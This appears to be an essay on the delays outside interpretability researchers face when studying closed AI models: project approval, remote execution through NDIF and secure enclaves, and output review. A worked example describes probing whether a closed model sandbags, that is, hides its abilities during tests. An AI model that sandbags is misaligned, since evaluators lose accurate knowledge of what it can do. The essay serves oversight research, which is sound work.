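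Ritchie's account is testimony from a specialist with long experience of these services, and he doesn't count the analyses that people dropped or the contracts they declined. Such a count would be hard to produce, since a study that nobody proposes leaves no record. But the rules make his account plausible. The National Center for Health Statistics requires a new application for a changed question, and ONS reviews requests to change a project the same way it reviews applications.

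Suppose an interpretability researcher changes her question three times, which is fewer changes than the invented truthfulness study might have needed, and each change takes as long to approve as the median ONS application. She would wait about 150 working days, or 30 weeks, for permission to do two weeks of exploratory work.

The UK Statistics Authority acknowledges the problem. Boyle writes that the panel already approves whole "programmes of research", and he promises to reduce the need for repeated applications with one hypothesis each. The Authority also consulted on new approval criteria between July and October 2026 (UK Statistics Authority, *Digital Economy Act 2017*, 2026).

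### How some custodians approve projects in days

The Virtual Microdata Laboratory, the predecessor of the Secure Research Service, published an expected approval time of 48 hours and met it, according to Ritchie. An administrator with no research background could do the first check, which was whether all the fields were complete. A small secretariat then carried out a more technical review. The full panel settled the principles when it first met in 2003, and again when the law changed in 2008. After each occasion, it saw almost none of the laboratory's applications.

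OpenSAFELY, the platform for English health records, approves projects almost as quickly today. Its review panel meets once a week, and Ritchie reports that almost all applicants get approval within a week of submitting. But before submitting, they talk to OpenSAFELY's researchers about whether the project is suitable and obtain ethical approval or the backing of a senior sponsor in the health service, which usually takes days and occasionally weeks.

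Ritchie calls the method behind both cases "precedent and exception". The custodian decides the first few applications carefully and records why it approved or refused them. A junior member of staff then compares each new application with the recorded decisions. If it resembles one that the custodian approved, the junior signs it off. If something is new, such as an unusual dataset, the junior only has to decide whether someone more senior should look at it. The senior person's decision becomes another precedent, so fewer applications need special attention over time.

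This works best when the form leaves little room for variation. Ritchie's university used to ask applicants for ethical approval to describe how they would store their data, and many answered badly. After staff replaced the question with a list of approved options and a box for "other", nobody chose "other". The UK's accreditation panel has moved in the same direction. In 2025 its secretariat approved 55% of projects without involving panel members. These approvals took an average of 0.63 working days, compared with 3.1 for more complex projects.

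In April 2023, researchers and data services designed an ideal application form at a workshop held for Ritchie's review. They all agreed that it should include an identity number for each researcher, a project title, a lay summary, a list of datasets, and start and end dates. Some also supported including a technical summary of likely outputs. Suggestions to include the methodology, a demonstration of feasibility or the place of publication did not win support. An exploratory researcher could complete the agreed form without inventing anything. But the organisers had told participants to ignore practical constraints and other people's attitudes, and the UK Statistics Authority had declined to attend, so the form is a better guide to what users and data services would like than to what the approving authorities would accept.

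*ReLEAF* goes further with "semi-trusted access", in which the custodian knows who the researchers are but does not closely review their purposes or plans before they first get access. This would remove the difficulty of getting approval before the question is known, but under the Five Safes a custodian who relaxes the check on projects would need tighter controls elsewhere.

Precedent speeds up approval only when reviewers have already handled similar applications. Nearly all applications to the Virtual Microdata Laboratory came from academic or government-funded projects that used datasets already in its catalogue, and OpenSAFELY has only a couple of datasets. A developer that receives its first application from an outside interpretability researcher has no earlier ones to compare it with.

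### Rewriting a narrow application

The first few applications to a developer matter more than usual because they will become precedents, so it helps if a researcher asks for permission in a form that the custodian could grant again. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a closed model sandbags, as in the audit by the UK AI Security Institute, might first propose to test one deception probe on one set of computer security tests. The invented example below shows how she could rewrite that proposal to set limits on the model, the people, the operations and the dates.

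| Field | Narrow version | Broader version with firm limits |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Test whether a deception probe at layer 40 predicts sandbagging on security tests | Find out whether the model hides abilities during tests, and which internal computations are involved |
| Model | The released version | The released version and two named earlier versions, on the developer's machines |
| People | Two named researchers | The same two, with clearance already complete |
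| Permitted operations | Train one probe and score 2,000 transcripts | Run prompts, read activations, train probes, patch, steer, and train temporary copies that the developer then deletes |
| Exclusions | None stated | Copying weights, reading customers' conversations, and seeking instructions for weapons |
| Outputs | One table of the probe's accuracy | Summary figures, graphs and short examples of text, but no files of activations or learned numbers |
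| Dates and resources | Six months | Twelve weeks from a fixed date, with a limit on computing time |
| Changes | Every change goes to the panel | No notice for listed operations, a decision within two working days on a new operation, and a new application for a new model or purpose |

Suppose harmless habits of speech set off the probe in the first experiment, as happened in the real audit. With the narrow permission, the researcher could report the probe's accuracy and would then have to stop. The method she had described would not cover finding out which words set off the probe, building a comparison that rules out the harmless explanation, or patching activations to test a new one. The broader permission covers all three, so she could start on them as soon as she saw the first result, if the arrangement for running experiments allowed it.

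She would still run into the limits sometimes. If she noticed that the model also favoured one political party, she would have to note it and ask permission before investigating, because political favouritism is unrelated to hidden abilities. If she wanted to compare the model with a newer one, she would have to apply again.

A developer would probably object most to letting her train temporary copies, since training can remove a model's safeguards. She should try hard to keep this permission because the real audit depended heavily on training. The developer might accept it if she could train only on an agreed list of tests and the copies never left its machines.

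The broader version is in some ways easier to enforce. Software can block a forbidden operation, record the permitted ones and close the account on the last day, but it can't reliably detect whether somebody is training a probe for the purpose stated on a form. The developer could also read the record each week and ask about anything that looked unrelated to the project.

If she has rehearsed on an open model, she can strengthen the application by attaching the working code, the results and her estimate of the longest chain of dependent steps. These give reviewers evidence that the project is feasible, without her having to pretend to know what she will find. She should also explain specifically why she needs the closed model. For instance, the open models available to her may not behave differently when they recognise a test.

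### What custodians object to

In *Data holder perspectives*, Ritchie describes interviews with senior people in UK government organisations that hold data. They worried that researchers might misunderstand the data, that results might breach confidentiality, and that findings might embarrass the department or appear in the press before it could comment. For these reasons, many wanted a role in approving projects. None said they would turn down a project because it might criticise government policy. Ritchie concentrated on people who had managed to change how their organisations worked, so he may have heard less from the most reluctant custodians.

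He replies that all these worries are about results. Vetting a proposal, he argues, is a crude way to control results because the custodian has to guess what they will be. Reviewers can judge confidentiality much better when they can see the actual table. A custodian who fears a surprise can ask to see the findings before publication. Researchers who misunderstand the data mostly waste their own time, and good documentation would help them more than a panel would.

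Ritchie proposes that custodians make two separate decisions. They would first decide whether the data should be available for research at all, and set a scope wide enough to cover almost any likely project. "Analysing labour market characteristics" would be specific enough. Each project would then go ahead unless the custodian could show that it fell outside that scope. A custodian who objected would have to explain why and amend the scope, so that later applicants knew what it allowed. The custodian would advise on projects and rarely refuse one.

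Not all of this carries over to AI developers. Ritchie says that an extra project costs the custodian almost nothing once it has approval, which is plausible for a table of tax records. But experiments on a very large model use expensive chips that the developer could use for other work, and its engineers may have to help. The broader application therefore needs a limit on computing time, and probably an agreement about who pays.

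The developer could also object that individually harmless results might be harmful together. For example, several hundred graphs of activations from an open-ended project could help someone work out the model's design. A reviewer who checks each file separately could miss this risk, so the permission should also cap total output and restrict it to summary figures where possible. Ritchie recognises a similar danger with personal data, where someone may learn about an individual by comparing two slightly different versions of a dataset.

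Embarrassment is harder to deal with. Ritchie can tell a government department that it has no good reason to refuse, because UK departments are expected to make their data available for research. A company has no such general duty, and it may lose customers if an outsider finds something alarming. It could reasonably ask for a short period to read the findings, correct errors and point out trade secrets. If it can also delay or veto publication, the researcher has given up her independence to get access. She should settle this in the contract before she starts, since she will have little bargaining power afterwards.

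A developer has less legal reason than a hospital to insist on a narrow purpose. Under the European Health Data Space, authorities may release only the records needed for the purpose stated in the application, because people have an interest in how others use records about them. Model weights are not records about people, although a model may have memorised some personal information. If the application excludes customers' conversations and the training data, most of the legal case for tying each experiment to a stated purpose no longer applies, and the developer's remaining concerns are secrecy, misuse and cost. Limits on operations, outputs and computing time address those concerns more directly than a detailed hypothesis would.

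## Running experiments: live sessions, queued jobs and pre-approved code

Once a custodian has approved a project, the researcher can start running experiments. Many interpretability experiments run in seconds, so her waiting time depends mostly on the steps before and after the computation. She may wait for a free machine, other people's jobs to finish, a large file to download, or somebody to read her code.

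She could work in three ways on a model she doesn't hold. In a live session, she runs commands whenever she likes on a machine that has the model in memory, as on a secure desktop. With queued jobs, she writes each experiment on her own computer and sends it to a server, which runs it automatically when its turn comes. With pre-approved code, she also sends each experiment to a server, but the server runs it only after the custodian approves the code. Queued jobs and pre-approved code are both forms of remote execution.

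| Arrangement | Wait before the first experiment | Wait for each new experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Live session | Getting a machine and loading the model | The computation |
| Queued jobs | Very little if the server keeps the model loaded | The queue, the computation and the download |
| Pre-approved code | Legal agreements and setting up the machine | Somebody's review of the code, then the computation |

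A custodian with a secret model may add a review of the results to any of these. The wait in the right-hand column matters most for exploratory work, because a project whose longest chain has nine dependent steps goes through it nine times.

### Live sessions

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed the parts of a live session on their own machine, using Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. Loading the model took 44 seconds, and an activation patching experiment on 32 prompts then took two seconds. At that speed, a researcher can easily make a new plot every few minutes, as Neel Nanda recommends for exploration.

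The drawback is that the machine has to keep the model in memory the whole time, even while she is thinking. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of memory on AI chips, so it has to be spread over many chips in several linked machines. Anthropic built a system called Garçon so that its staff could attach any code to a large model on a remote cluster. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that it is unsafe for several people to run arbitrary code on one copy of a model, so every Garçon user needs a separate copy.

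A developer is unlikely to reserve that much hardware for an outsider indefinitely. It would more likely offer sessions of a fixed length, and the researcher would mostly wait before each one. If she found something odd on the last afternoon of a session, she would have to book another to follow it up.

### How NNsight and NDIF run a queued experiment

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research computing service, lets many researchers share one copy of a model, which they access through a programming library called NNsight. NDIF and NNsight together are the service for open models mentioned earlier. They depend on a way of writing an experiment so that someone else's machine can run it.

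NNsight treats a model as a computation graph, a map of the model's operations and the values that pass between them. A researcher's experiment adds its own operations, which form the intervention graph. Connections called getters carry values from the model into the intervention graph, and setters carry values from the intervention graph back into the model.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with two prompts, one asking which city the Colosseum is in and the other asking the same about the Louvre. A getter takes the activations for "Colosseum" at an early layer, and a setter puts them in place of the activations for "Louvre". The model then completes the Louvre prompt with "Rome" instead of "Paris", which is evidence that those activations carry the landmark's identity.

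The researcher writes this as a few lines of Python on her own computer. NNsight records the lines as a graph rather than running them immediately, converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF, where it joins a queue. When its turn comes, the server runs the model, carries out her operations at the points she chose, and sends back the values she marked for saving. PyPI's *nnsight* page for the November 2026 version still describes this approach, in which the researcher specifies what should happen when the model runs and the same code works on a laptop or remotely.

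The combined graph cannot contain a loop. For example, she can't read a value at layer 20 and write it into layer 5 during the same run, because the value at layer 20 depends on layer 5. She would have to run the model twice.

A researcher can catch many mistakes before submitting a job to the queue. NNsight can pass placeholders through a copy of the model that has the right dimensions but no weights, and report any parts of the experiment that do not fit together. This helps catch typing errors, but not experiments that run without errors and answer the wrong question. The check would be harder to offer for a closed model, since its dimensions may be secret. The developer could supply a mock model with different dimensions, but some errors would appear only on the real one.

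Running experiments remotely adds little time. Setting up Llama 3.1 70B through NDIF took 0.7 seconds, because the server already had the model in memory. Patching took 2.4 seconds, compared with 2.0 on the group's own machine. Given these times, a researcher would have to run a little over 100 patching experiments before her own machine's faster runs made up for its longer loading time. The benefit is smaller for small models. Patching Llama 3.1 8B took 1.0 second through NDIF and 0.3 seconds locally, because communication adds roughly the same delay whatever the model's size.

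Those timings don't include delays caused by other users. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also simulated between 1 and 100 people sending short requests to the 8B model at once. Because the server ran the requests one after another, the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users and became less predictable. If 50 one-second requests arrive together, the last researcher waits less than a minute, but if the requests are ten-minute training runs, she waits more than eight hours.

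### Bundling several runs into one session

An investigation that needs many runs of the model could spend most of its time queueing, because each request has to wait its turn. NNsight has a feature for this called a session (unlike a live session, it involves no interaction). The researcher writes several traces, each one run of the model with her operations inserted, and sends them as a single request. The server runs them in order, and later traces can use values from earlier ones without her having to download those values and upload them again.

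Sample code in the paper trains a probe on Llama 3.1 405B by going through three small batches of text 50 times, which requires 150 runs of the model. In a session, these runs wait in the queue once, instead of 150 times as separate requests. The researcher could also add a trace that steers the model with the pattern the probe has learned, and receive the probe's accuracy and the effect of steering together.

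However, she has to write every trace before she sees any result. A session suits steps that a program can connect, such as training a probe and then using it. If she needs to interpret a graph before continuing, the session has to end, and her next experiment goes back to the queue. In the invented study of truthfulness, a session could have trained the probes and patched every layer in one request, but she would still have had to look at the outputs to notice that the model was writing "cold" instead of "hot".

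Long sessions may also be unpopular with other users. If the server finishes one request before starting the next, a researcher who bundles an hour of work into one request avoids many short waits, but everyone behind her has to wait an hour. A shared service probably needs a time limit on requests or a separate queue for long ones.

### What happened when 16 researchers shared a server

A trial with real users is more informative than one with simulated users, who send tidy requests. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues set up a European version of NDIF at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany and describe it in *eDIF* (2025). They ran a pilot from 12 May to 25 June 2025 with 16 researchers from seven countries, chosen from 29 applicants. The participants mostly patched activations and used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would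 predict if it stopped there.

Activity started slowly and peaked in the last week, with more than 700 requests in one day, or about 44 per participant if all 16 were active. A script can send dozens of requests without anybody looking at the results in between, so this figure doesn't show how many steps depended on earlier results. If a custodian checked every request by hand, at five minutes each, 700 requests would take one reviewer about 58 hours.

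The server ran requests in the order they arrived and completed most of them, though models occasionally froze and jobs stopped partway. The longest delay that Heithoff and colleagues report was downloading activations after the computation. This sometimes took up to 30 minutes, hundreds of times longer than running a patching experiment.

The files are large because a model produces activations for every token at every layer. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and produces 8,192 numbers per token at each layer. At two bytes per number, that is about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a passage of 1,000 tokens. A hundred such passages would take about 36 minutes to download at 60 megabytes per second.

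The researcher can avoid most of this by doing more of the analysis on the server. For example, the server can train a probe and return one accuracy figure per layer, so the activations never leave the server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found the same advantage when they compared NDIF with Petals, which sends activations to the user's computer for editing and then back again. Both systems took similar times to run a model normally, but NDIF was much faster at patching because it edited the activations and calculated the scores on the server. For a closed model, doing more of the analysis on the server would also leave much less for a reviewer to check.

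To cut their waiting further, participants in the pilot asked to run a sequence of steps as one task, switch between models during a session, and have the system retry automatically when a connection dropped. Switching was difficult because the three main models needed one, two and five of the server's eight chips, which left none for another model.

About half of those who gave feedback estimated that the service saved them 10% to 30% of their time. Another third estimated 30% to 50%, and one person more than 50%. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback, and the percentages would fit as few as six people. The estimates also came from researchers who had applied to use the service, so they are weak evidence of how much time it would save others.

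The pilot also had trouble with supercomputer scheduling. The team tried to install the system at a university computing centre in Erlangen, which had eight newer chips with four times as much memory each. A supercomputer normally gives each job some machines for a limited time, but NDIF has to keep a model loaded so that researchers can send requests at any moment. When the job's time runs out, the model disappears from memory and everyone has to wait for a new allocation. This lengthened turnaround times during testing, and Heithoff and colleagues concluded that time-limited allocations are incompatible with a service that has to run continuously.

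A custodian with a shared supercomputer would therefore have to set some chips aside permanently or open the service only at certain hours. An AI developer has an advantage because it already keeps its released models loaded for customers. The software that serves customers usually doesn't give access to activations, but NNsight now works with vLLM, a widely used serving program, so it may become easier to combine customer service with interpretability research.

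NDIF and eDIF are a good test of how fast remote experiments can be, but they serve open-weight models, so no reviewer reads the results. NDIF blocks direct access to the weights and restricts requests to a list of permitted operations instead of having a person approve the code. But the list is mainly meant to stop users from interfering with each other, and anyone can download the weights elsewhere. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues believe that companies could adopt the system for closed models. A company that did so would have to check whether permitted operations could reveal the weights, for example by returning products of weights and activations.

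### When both parties have to approve the code

Custodians of secret material have so far tended to require a person's approval before code runs on it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a simple case from 2023 involving the French video site Dailymotion and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying private data. Dailymotion gave outside researchers mock data to develop their code on. The researchers proposed to test whether the site's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and submitted their code with an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run on the real data. The researchers found no disproportionate promotion of such videos.

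In that study, only Dailymotion had information to keep confidential. In a model audit, the evaluator may also need to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model on them. OpenMined's later projects therefore use a secure enclave, which is hardware that encrypts what it is processing and can prove which software it is running. The evaluator supplies the questions, the developer supplies the model, and neither sees the other's input.

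The proof is useful only if both parties know what the software does. A badly written or malicious program could send the weights to the evaluator or the questions to the developer, and the enclave would still prove that it had run that program. Each party therefore has to examine the code before agreeing to run it, and again when it changes.

In 2024 OpenMined ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). It showed that two organisations could each approve or block a computation on shared hardware. According to Beers and Toner, the evaluation took under two hours once the model and the questions were in the enclave. But the trial used only GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, and five rows of a public set of biology questions. The two hours are a poor guide to how long an audit would take, because they exclude the time people spent reaching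 agreement and the model was tiny by current standards.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, more realistic test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model from Google DeepMind, in an enclave on Google's cloud service. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit evaluator, tested the model with unpublished prompts about dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts on harmful content in a local context. The setup hid the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

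Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps. The table's last column is an inference from how the steps work, because both evaluations used fixed tests and neither required changes to the code after the results were seen.

| Step | Needed again when the evaluator changes her code? |
|---|---|
| 1. The parties gather the model, tests and code, and agree to work together | No, unless the change goes beyond what they agreed |
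| 2. One party starts the enclave | No, if it is still running |
| 3. Each party checks the enclave's signed record of its software | No, if it is the same enclave with the same software |
| 4. They exchange mock versions for practice (optional) | Only if the two sides' code has to connect differently |
| 5. Each party uploads its code and private material | Yes, for the new code |
| 6. Each party reads and approves the other's code | Yes, for the developer |
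| 7. The enclave runs the code and releases the result | Yes |

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of encryption below 5%. They name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck but don't say how long either takes. An exploratory researcher would negotiate the legal agreement once, much like project approval, so it would mainly affect when she can start. She would need another code review each time a new idea required new code. If the developer took two working days over each review, a project with nine rounds of new code would wait 18 working days for reviews, even if every experiment ran in seconds.

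Some rounds could avoid the review. Google could not see the evaluators' prompts, so new prompts for the same code would presumably have given it nothing new to read. In the invented study of truthfulness, two of the researcher's six rounds (retraining the probe on reworded examples and trying the neurons on unrelated prompts) needed only new text. The other four needed new code, unless she had written the original program to cover them.

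She can also submit several experiments together. OpenMined's *Jobs API (.jobs)* explains that its software, PySyft, runs each code request as a separate job on the data owner's server, and that a researcher can run jobs in parallel while she does other work. PySyft also handled submission and approval in the Gemini evaluations. Running jobs in parallel helps when one review covers a wide batch, but she still has to wait for the next review to try anything unplanned that the results suggest.

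The developer's review would probably be harder for interpretability than it was for these tests. A fixed test gives the model prompts and collects its replies, which any paying customer can do. Code that reads activations or gradients could reveal something about the weights, so a reviewer would have to work out what each returned value might give away, which may take a long time even for a short script.

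When programs are long or secret, each side may also want to hide part of its own code. Trask and colleagues propose that a party could redact sections if software confirmed that the hidden parts used only functions from an agreed list, none of which could send data out of the enclave. Google's side of the project did not fully meet this condition, because its software for running Gemini used proprietary functions that the team judged too difficult to replace. The evaluators therefore could not inspect or check all of that software. Google told AVERI about the gap, and AVERI accepted the arrangement. That was a reasonable decision for a pilot, but the full procedure, with every function either visible or on the list, has yet to run on a closed model of this kind.

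### Interpretability on an isolated network

Security requirements may make code approval more common, including for a developer's own staff. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of rules for protecting the most capable models from attacks by the best-equipped states. The group behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5 (Security Level 5) by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

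Under the draft, a developer would keep the protected models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, further isolated areas called Weight Enclaves would hold the systems that use the weights directly. A Weight Enclave is a guarded part of a data centre and may contain many machines, unlike a secure enclave, which is a feature of a chip. The draft lists interpretability among the activities that belong in a Weight Enclave, along with training, fine-tuning and running the model normally. Only software the developer has specifically authorised may run there, and all code must first pass testing and be digitally signed.

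Unlike NDIF's users, who send experiments from their universities, a researcher on such a network would have to work at an approved site. To enter the secure areas unescorted, she would need the highest of five levels of staff clearance. If the developer applied the signing rule to each research script, she would have to wait for approval before running new code even inside the facility, and would lose the quick results that usually justify travelling to a secure room.

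Large downloads would be a problem too. The draft requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, so that a thief could not copy the weights out quickly even if other defences failed. Anything above the limit has to travel on encrypted storage devices. If an experiment returned 130 gigabytes of activations, as in the hundred-passage example above, they might have to leave that way, whereas a table of probe accuracies would easily fit within the limit.

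The draft is at version 0.1 and its requirements may change. It does not settle how to test and sign research code that researchers rewrite several times an hour. A developer might sign one program that accepts a limited range of experiments, so researchers could vary the layer or the prompts without a new signature. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that current AI chips have no mechanism to stop someone from combining individually authorised operations to smuggle data out, so the developer would have to consider what the permitted experiments could reveal together. The developer would have a practical reason to make approval fast, because its own interpretability team would work under the same rules.

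## Getting results out through output review

An experiment may run in two seconds, but the researcher may have to wait a week to use the result if a reviewer has to clear it. She applies for project approval once, but she needs output review every time she wants to take something out of the secure environment. Under remote execution, she may need a review before she can see any result.

She first chooses the files she wants released, explains what they contain and notifies the checkers. The Honest Broker Service's *Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026), the rules for researchers using Northern Ireland's health and social care records, require her to label every table clearly and supply the counts behind every graph. A checker reads the files and approves or rejects them, and at many facilities a second checker does the same.

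The checkers are usually the facility's own staff. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024), a guide that draws on a meeting of practitioners from 15 organisations, suggests that junior staff clear routine results and pass unusual ones to senior colleagues. It recommends hiring outside experts only for kinds of output that rarely come up. OpenSAFELY has also trained collaborators at two universities to check outputs.

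If a checker finds a problem, the facility may release part of the request or none of it, and sends the researcher an explanation. SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) gives the example of a table that breaks down heart attacks in one area by gender and ethnicity. Only one Asian man in the table has had a heart attack, so someone might recognise him. The checker rejects the table, and the researcher merges some groups or hides the figure, then resubmits the table.

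The researcher then has to wait again. ONS once told researchers that output requests took five working days, and that the count restarted when they answered a query. If a checker asked a question on day four and the researcher replied the next day, she could wait ten working days. The question might not be about confidentiality, since the Honest Broker Service also rejects results that its staff find hard to understand. Green and colleagues recommend that checkers telephone the researcher, because a short call can settle a small doubt faster than a series of emails.

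### How much of the wait is work

OpenSAFELY's reviewers received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022. They answered 49% within two days and 91% within seven, according to the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service*. In the last three months of that period, they logged how long they spent on 75 of the requests. About 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% took less than half an hour.

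Most of the delay was therefore time spent waiting for a reviewer to start. By late 2022, OpenSAFELY was receiving more than 40 requests a month. If two checkers each spent 15 minutes on every request, 40 requests would take 20 hours, or about half a week's work for one person. A custodian in this position could cut most of the delay by having reviewers available sooner, without making their checks any less careful. A reviewer who can always start within the hour will sometimes have nothing to review, though.

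The two-day and seven-day figures measure the time to OpenSAFELY's first reply, which might be a rejection. A researcher whose table needs correcting waits longer for its release, but the Bennett Institute does not report how much longer. The number of requests also does not reliably show how many experiments researchers ran, because they could see summary results inside the secure zone before requesting release. The median across 84 projects was two requests per project, but about 40% of projects had made more than five, and many were unfinished.

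ONS has far more users, with more than 800 projects in its Secure Research Service. Two independent checkers must review every output by hand, according to *SOAR*, a project page from DARE UK, a UK programme for research on sensitive data. In May 2023, ONS began asking researchers to allow at least ten working days for review instead of five. By that November, the recent average was closer to 15, according to ONS's *Service updates*, because of high demand during a move to a new system.

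More recent figures are scarce. ONS's quarterly timings, last updated in October 2026, cover project approval and data access but not output review. The Honest Broker Service's February 2026 rules set time limits but don't include actual review times.

| Custodian | Date | Time for output review | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSAFELY | July 2021 to October 2022 | 49% within 2 days, 91% within 7 | Measured, to first reply |
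| ONS | Before May 2023 | 5 working days | Expected time |
| ONS | November 2023 | About 15 working days | Recent average |
| Honest Broker Service | February 2026 | Up to 20 working days for final outputs, 5 for conference and journal abstracts | Limit |

### Cutting the wait without weakening the check

Two checkers add the most delay when the second waits for the first to finish. If each takes a day to get round to a request, the researcher waits two days, but only one if they work in parallel. Green and colleagues still favour checking in sequence because the second checker doesn't waste time on files that the first rejects, though they warn that the second may trust the first too much. A custodian who cares most about speed could choose parallel checks and accept some wasted work.

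Custodians can also lose time by setting generous targets. Green and colleagues found that response times gradually rise when a service extends its target, and that a long target makes it harder for managers to argue for more staff. In their example, a service clears 85% of requests in a day and another 10% in three days, while the remaining 5% need new thinking and could take any amount of time. They would promise everyone a reply within three days rather than extend the target to ten days because of a few hard cases. The reply to a difficult request could simply explain that it needs longer.

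Some reviewers also do work that has little to do with confidentiality. They may read whole papers when they need only the statistics, comment on the quality of the analysis, or check that the results fall within the project's approved scope. Green and colleagues recommend dropping all three from routine review. They knew of only two cases of results outside the approved scope, both obvious, and suspect that researchers exceed their scope most often where changing it is slow. A developer that approved projects more broadly would therefore have less reason to check scope during output review.

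Data owners sometimes ask to see results before release, which adds a delay that the reviewers cannot control. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be a security or legal team. Green and colleagues advise agreeing on a firm response time, making the data owner's opinion advisory where possible, and recording this delay separately so that everyone can see where the time goes.

### What software has done so far

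The SACRO project (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) developed software that checks a result as the researcher produces it. She adds a short prefix to her usual table command, and the software marks any figures that fail the facility's rules. She can fix the table immediately, ask for an exception or delete it. When she submits her results, the reviewer sees the same warnings, with the problem cells highlighted, and decides what to release.

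This could save time by preventing rejections, since the researcher learns of an obvious problem in seconds instead of days. The SACRO statement also suggests that facilities could use one human checker instead of two. Making each check quicker would matter less. If a request waits two days for a ten-minute check, halving the check time saves the researcher only five minutes, although it frees reviewers to start on the next request sooner.

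There is better evidence that the software is accurate than that it saves time. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, a 2023 report by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, describes a test at Grampian Data Safe Haven, a Scottish facility. Staff there ran the software on code and files from past projects and found it as accurate as a human checker. Smith and colleagues expected the software to save time but did not measure any savings. They also predicted that most UK facilities would have it before the end of 2025.

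In 2025, two of the largest facilities were still testing the software. ONS ran the SOAR project (Semi-Automated Output Assessment and Review) to compare the software with its own manual checks. Partway through the project, DARE UK reported that the team had got the Python version working inside ONS but had compatibility problems with the versions for the statistics programs Stata and R. DARE UK announced the final reports of SOAR and five related projects in mid-2026. The announcement gives no figure for time saved, and lists governance, policy and coordination as particular barriers to wider use.

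The UK Data Service is testing the same approach at SecureLab through its SOCRATES project (Scaling Output Checking, Release and Accreditation in Trusted Research Environments). According to its *SOCRATES* page, the project is planned to run from August 2025 to October 2026 and to produce evidence on efficiency. It was still running when DARE UK announced the other reports.

One of the other projects, VISTA, deployed the software at a health data facility in the east of England. According to slides from a DARE UK webinar (2026), checks of routine descriptive statistics became more consistent. Staff still had to review complex outputs by hand, because the software does not support every method or type of graph. An interpretability researcher would probably produce many such outputs.

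### Why interpretability results take longer to clear

Existing reviewers mostly check tables and ordinary statistical models. An interpretability researcher might want to export a heat map of activations, a list of features with examples of the text that triggers them, several hundred conversations, or a trained probe. The reviewer would have to work out what each one could reveal. For a closed model, that could include details of the weights and design as well as any personal information the model had memorised.

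Some of these files would not reach review. The Honest Broker Service may refuse JSON files, which programmers often use to store model conversations, because its staff cannot fully check them. ONS allows researchers to use machine learning but not to export the model files, so they could not export a trained probe. Green and colleagues add that systems which keep a copy of everything released may be unable to handle very large files, such as medical scans. The 130 gigabytes of activations in the earlier example could cause the same problem.

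Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed 22 operators of secure data centres and found that only five allowed researchers to export AI models, although another five would consider it. Nine described checking algorithms, software and scripts as very challenging, because someone could hide data in them. A model can also memorise data without anyone intending it. None of the 22 thought software could yet replace people in checking exports.

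Specialised software can test whether a trained model reveals its training data, but it can also be slow. The VISTA team reported long running times, complicated setup and little indication of a test's progress. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2023 that review could take over ten days at busier facilities, and typically longer for machine learning outputs. These times are only a rough guide to what interpretability researchers might face, because those reviewers were protecting people's records, while a developer's reviewers would mainly be protecting the model.

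The lack of precedents may matter more than the technical difficulty. Green and colleagues sort outputs by familiarity, from "runners", which reviewers see all the time, to "aliens", which they have never seen. A junior checker or a program can clear a runner, but an alien needs a senior person and perhaps a new policy. When a developer hosts its first outside interpretability researcher, nearly everything the researcher produces will be an alien at first.

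She can make her results familiar to reviewers by keeping to a few formats. For example, she and the developer might agree on a table of probe accuracy by layer, a table of how often the model shows a given behavior with and without steering, and a page of short text examples. The first table might take a week to clear while reviewers discuss what it could reveal. For the tenth, a junior checker would only have to confirm that it had the same columns as the earlier ones and no more detail.

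An interpretability researcher should submit unusual files separately from routine ones. Green and colleagues suggest that researchers sort their own outputs into easy and difficult requests, though they knew of no facility that required it. If she puts a probe file in the same request as an accuracy table, the table may have to wait until someone decides what to do about the probe. For machine learning projects, Green and colleagues also advise researchers to discuss likely outputs with the facility's specialists early on. She could do this while she rehearses on an open model, and bring sample files.

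### Batching and how to spot it

Suppose review takes five working days however many files a request contains. If a researcher who makes one graph a day submitted each graph as she finished it, she would have to fill in a form and answer queries every day. Saving up 20 graphs and sending them together is less trouble. She may also include graphs she might need later, because requesting them separately would mean waiting another five days.

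Custodians often encourage researchers to group their outputs into fewer releases. OpenSAFELY asks projects to do this where possible. Kavianpour and colleagues found that some facilities limit the number of exports or charge more for frequent use, and one allowed only two releases for a bachelor's or master's project. Such rules save staff time and ease concerns about what separate releases could reveal when combined.

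But large requests can slow everyone down. The Honest Broker Service asks researchers not to submit results they don't need, because checking them takes a lot of time. The Bennett Institute reports that in OpenSAFELY's log, the few requests that took 30 to 40 minutes used just over 30% of the reviewers' time. If large requests cause reviewers to fall behind, turnaround gets longer, and researchers have more reason to make the next request large too.

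A custodian can look for this in its own records. Green and colleagues suggest logging, among other things, the size of requests, how they are spread among projects, and the times from submission to first response and to final release. Comparing the date a researcher created each file with the date she submitted it would be especially informative. In the invented log below, review slows from two days to ten.

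| Monthly figure from the log | When review took 2 days | When review took 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per active project | 4 | 1 |
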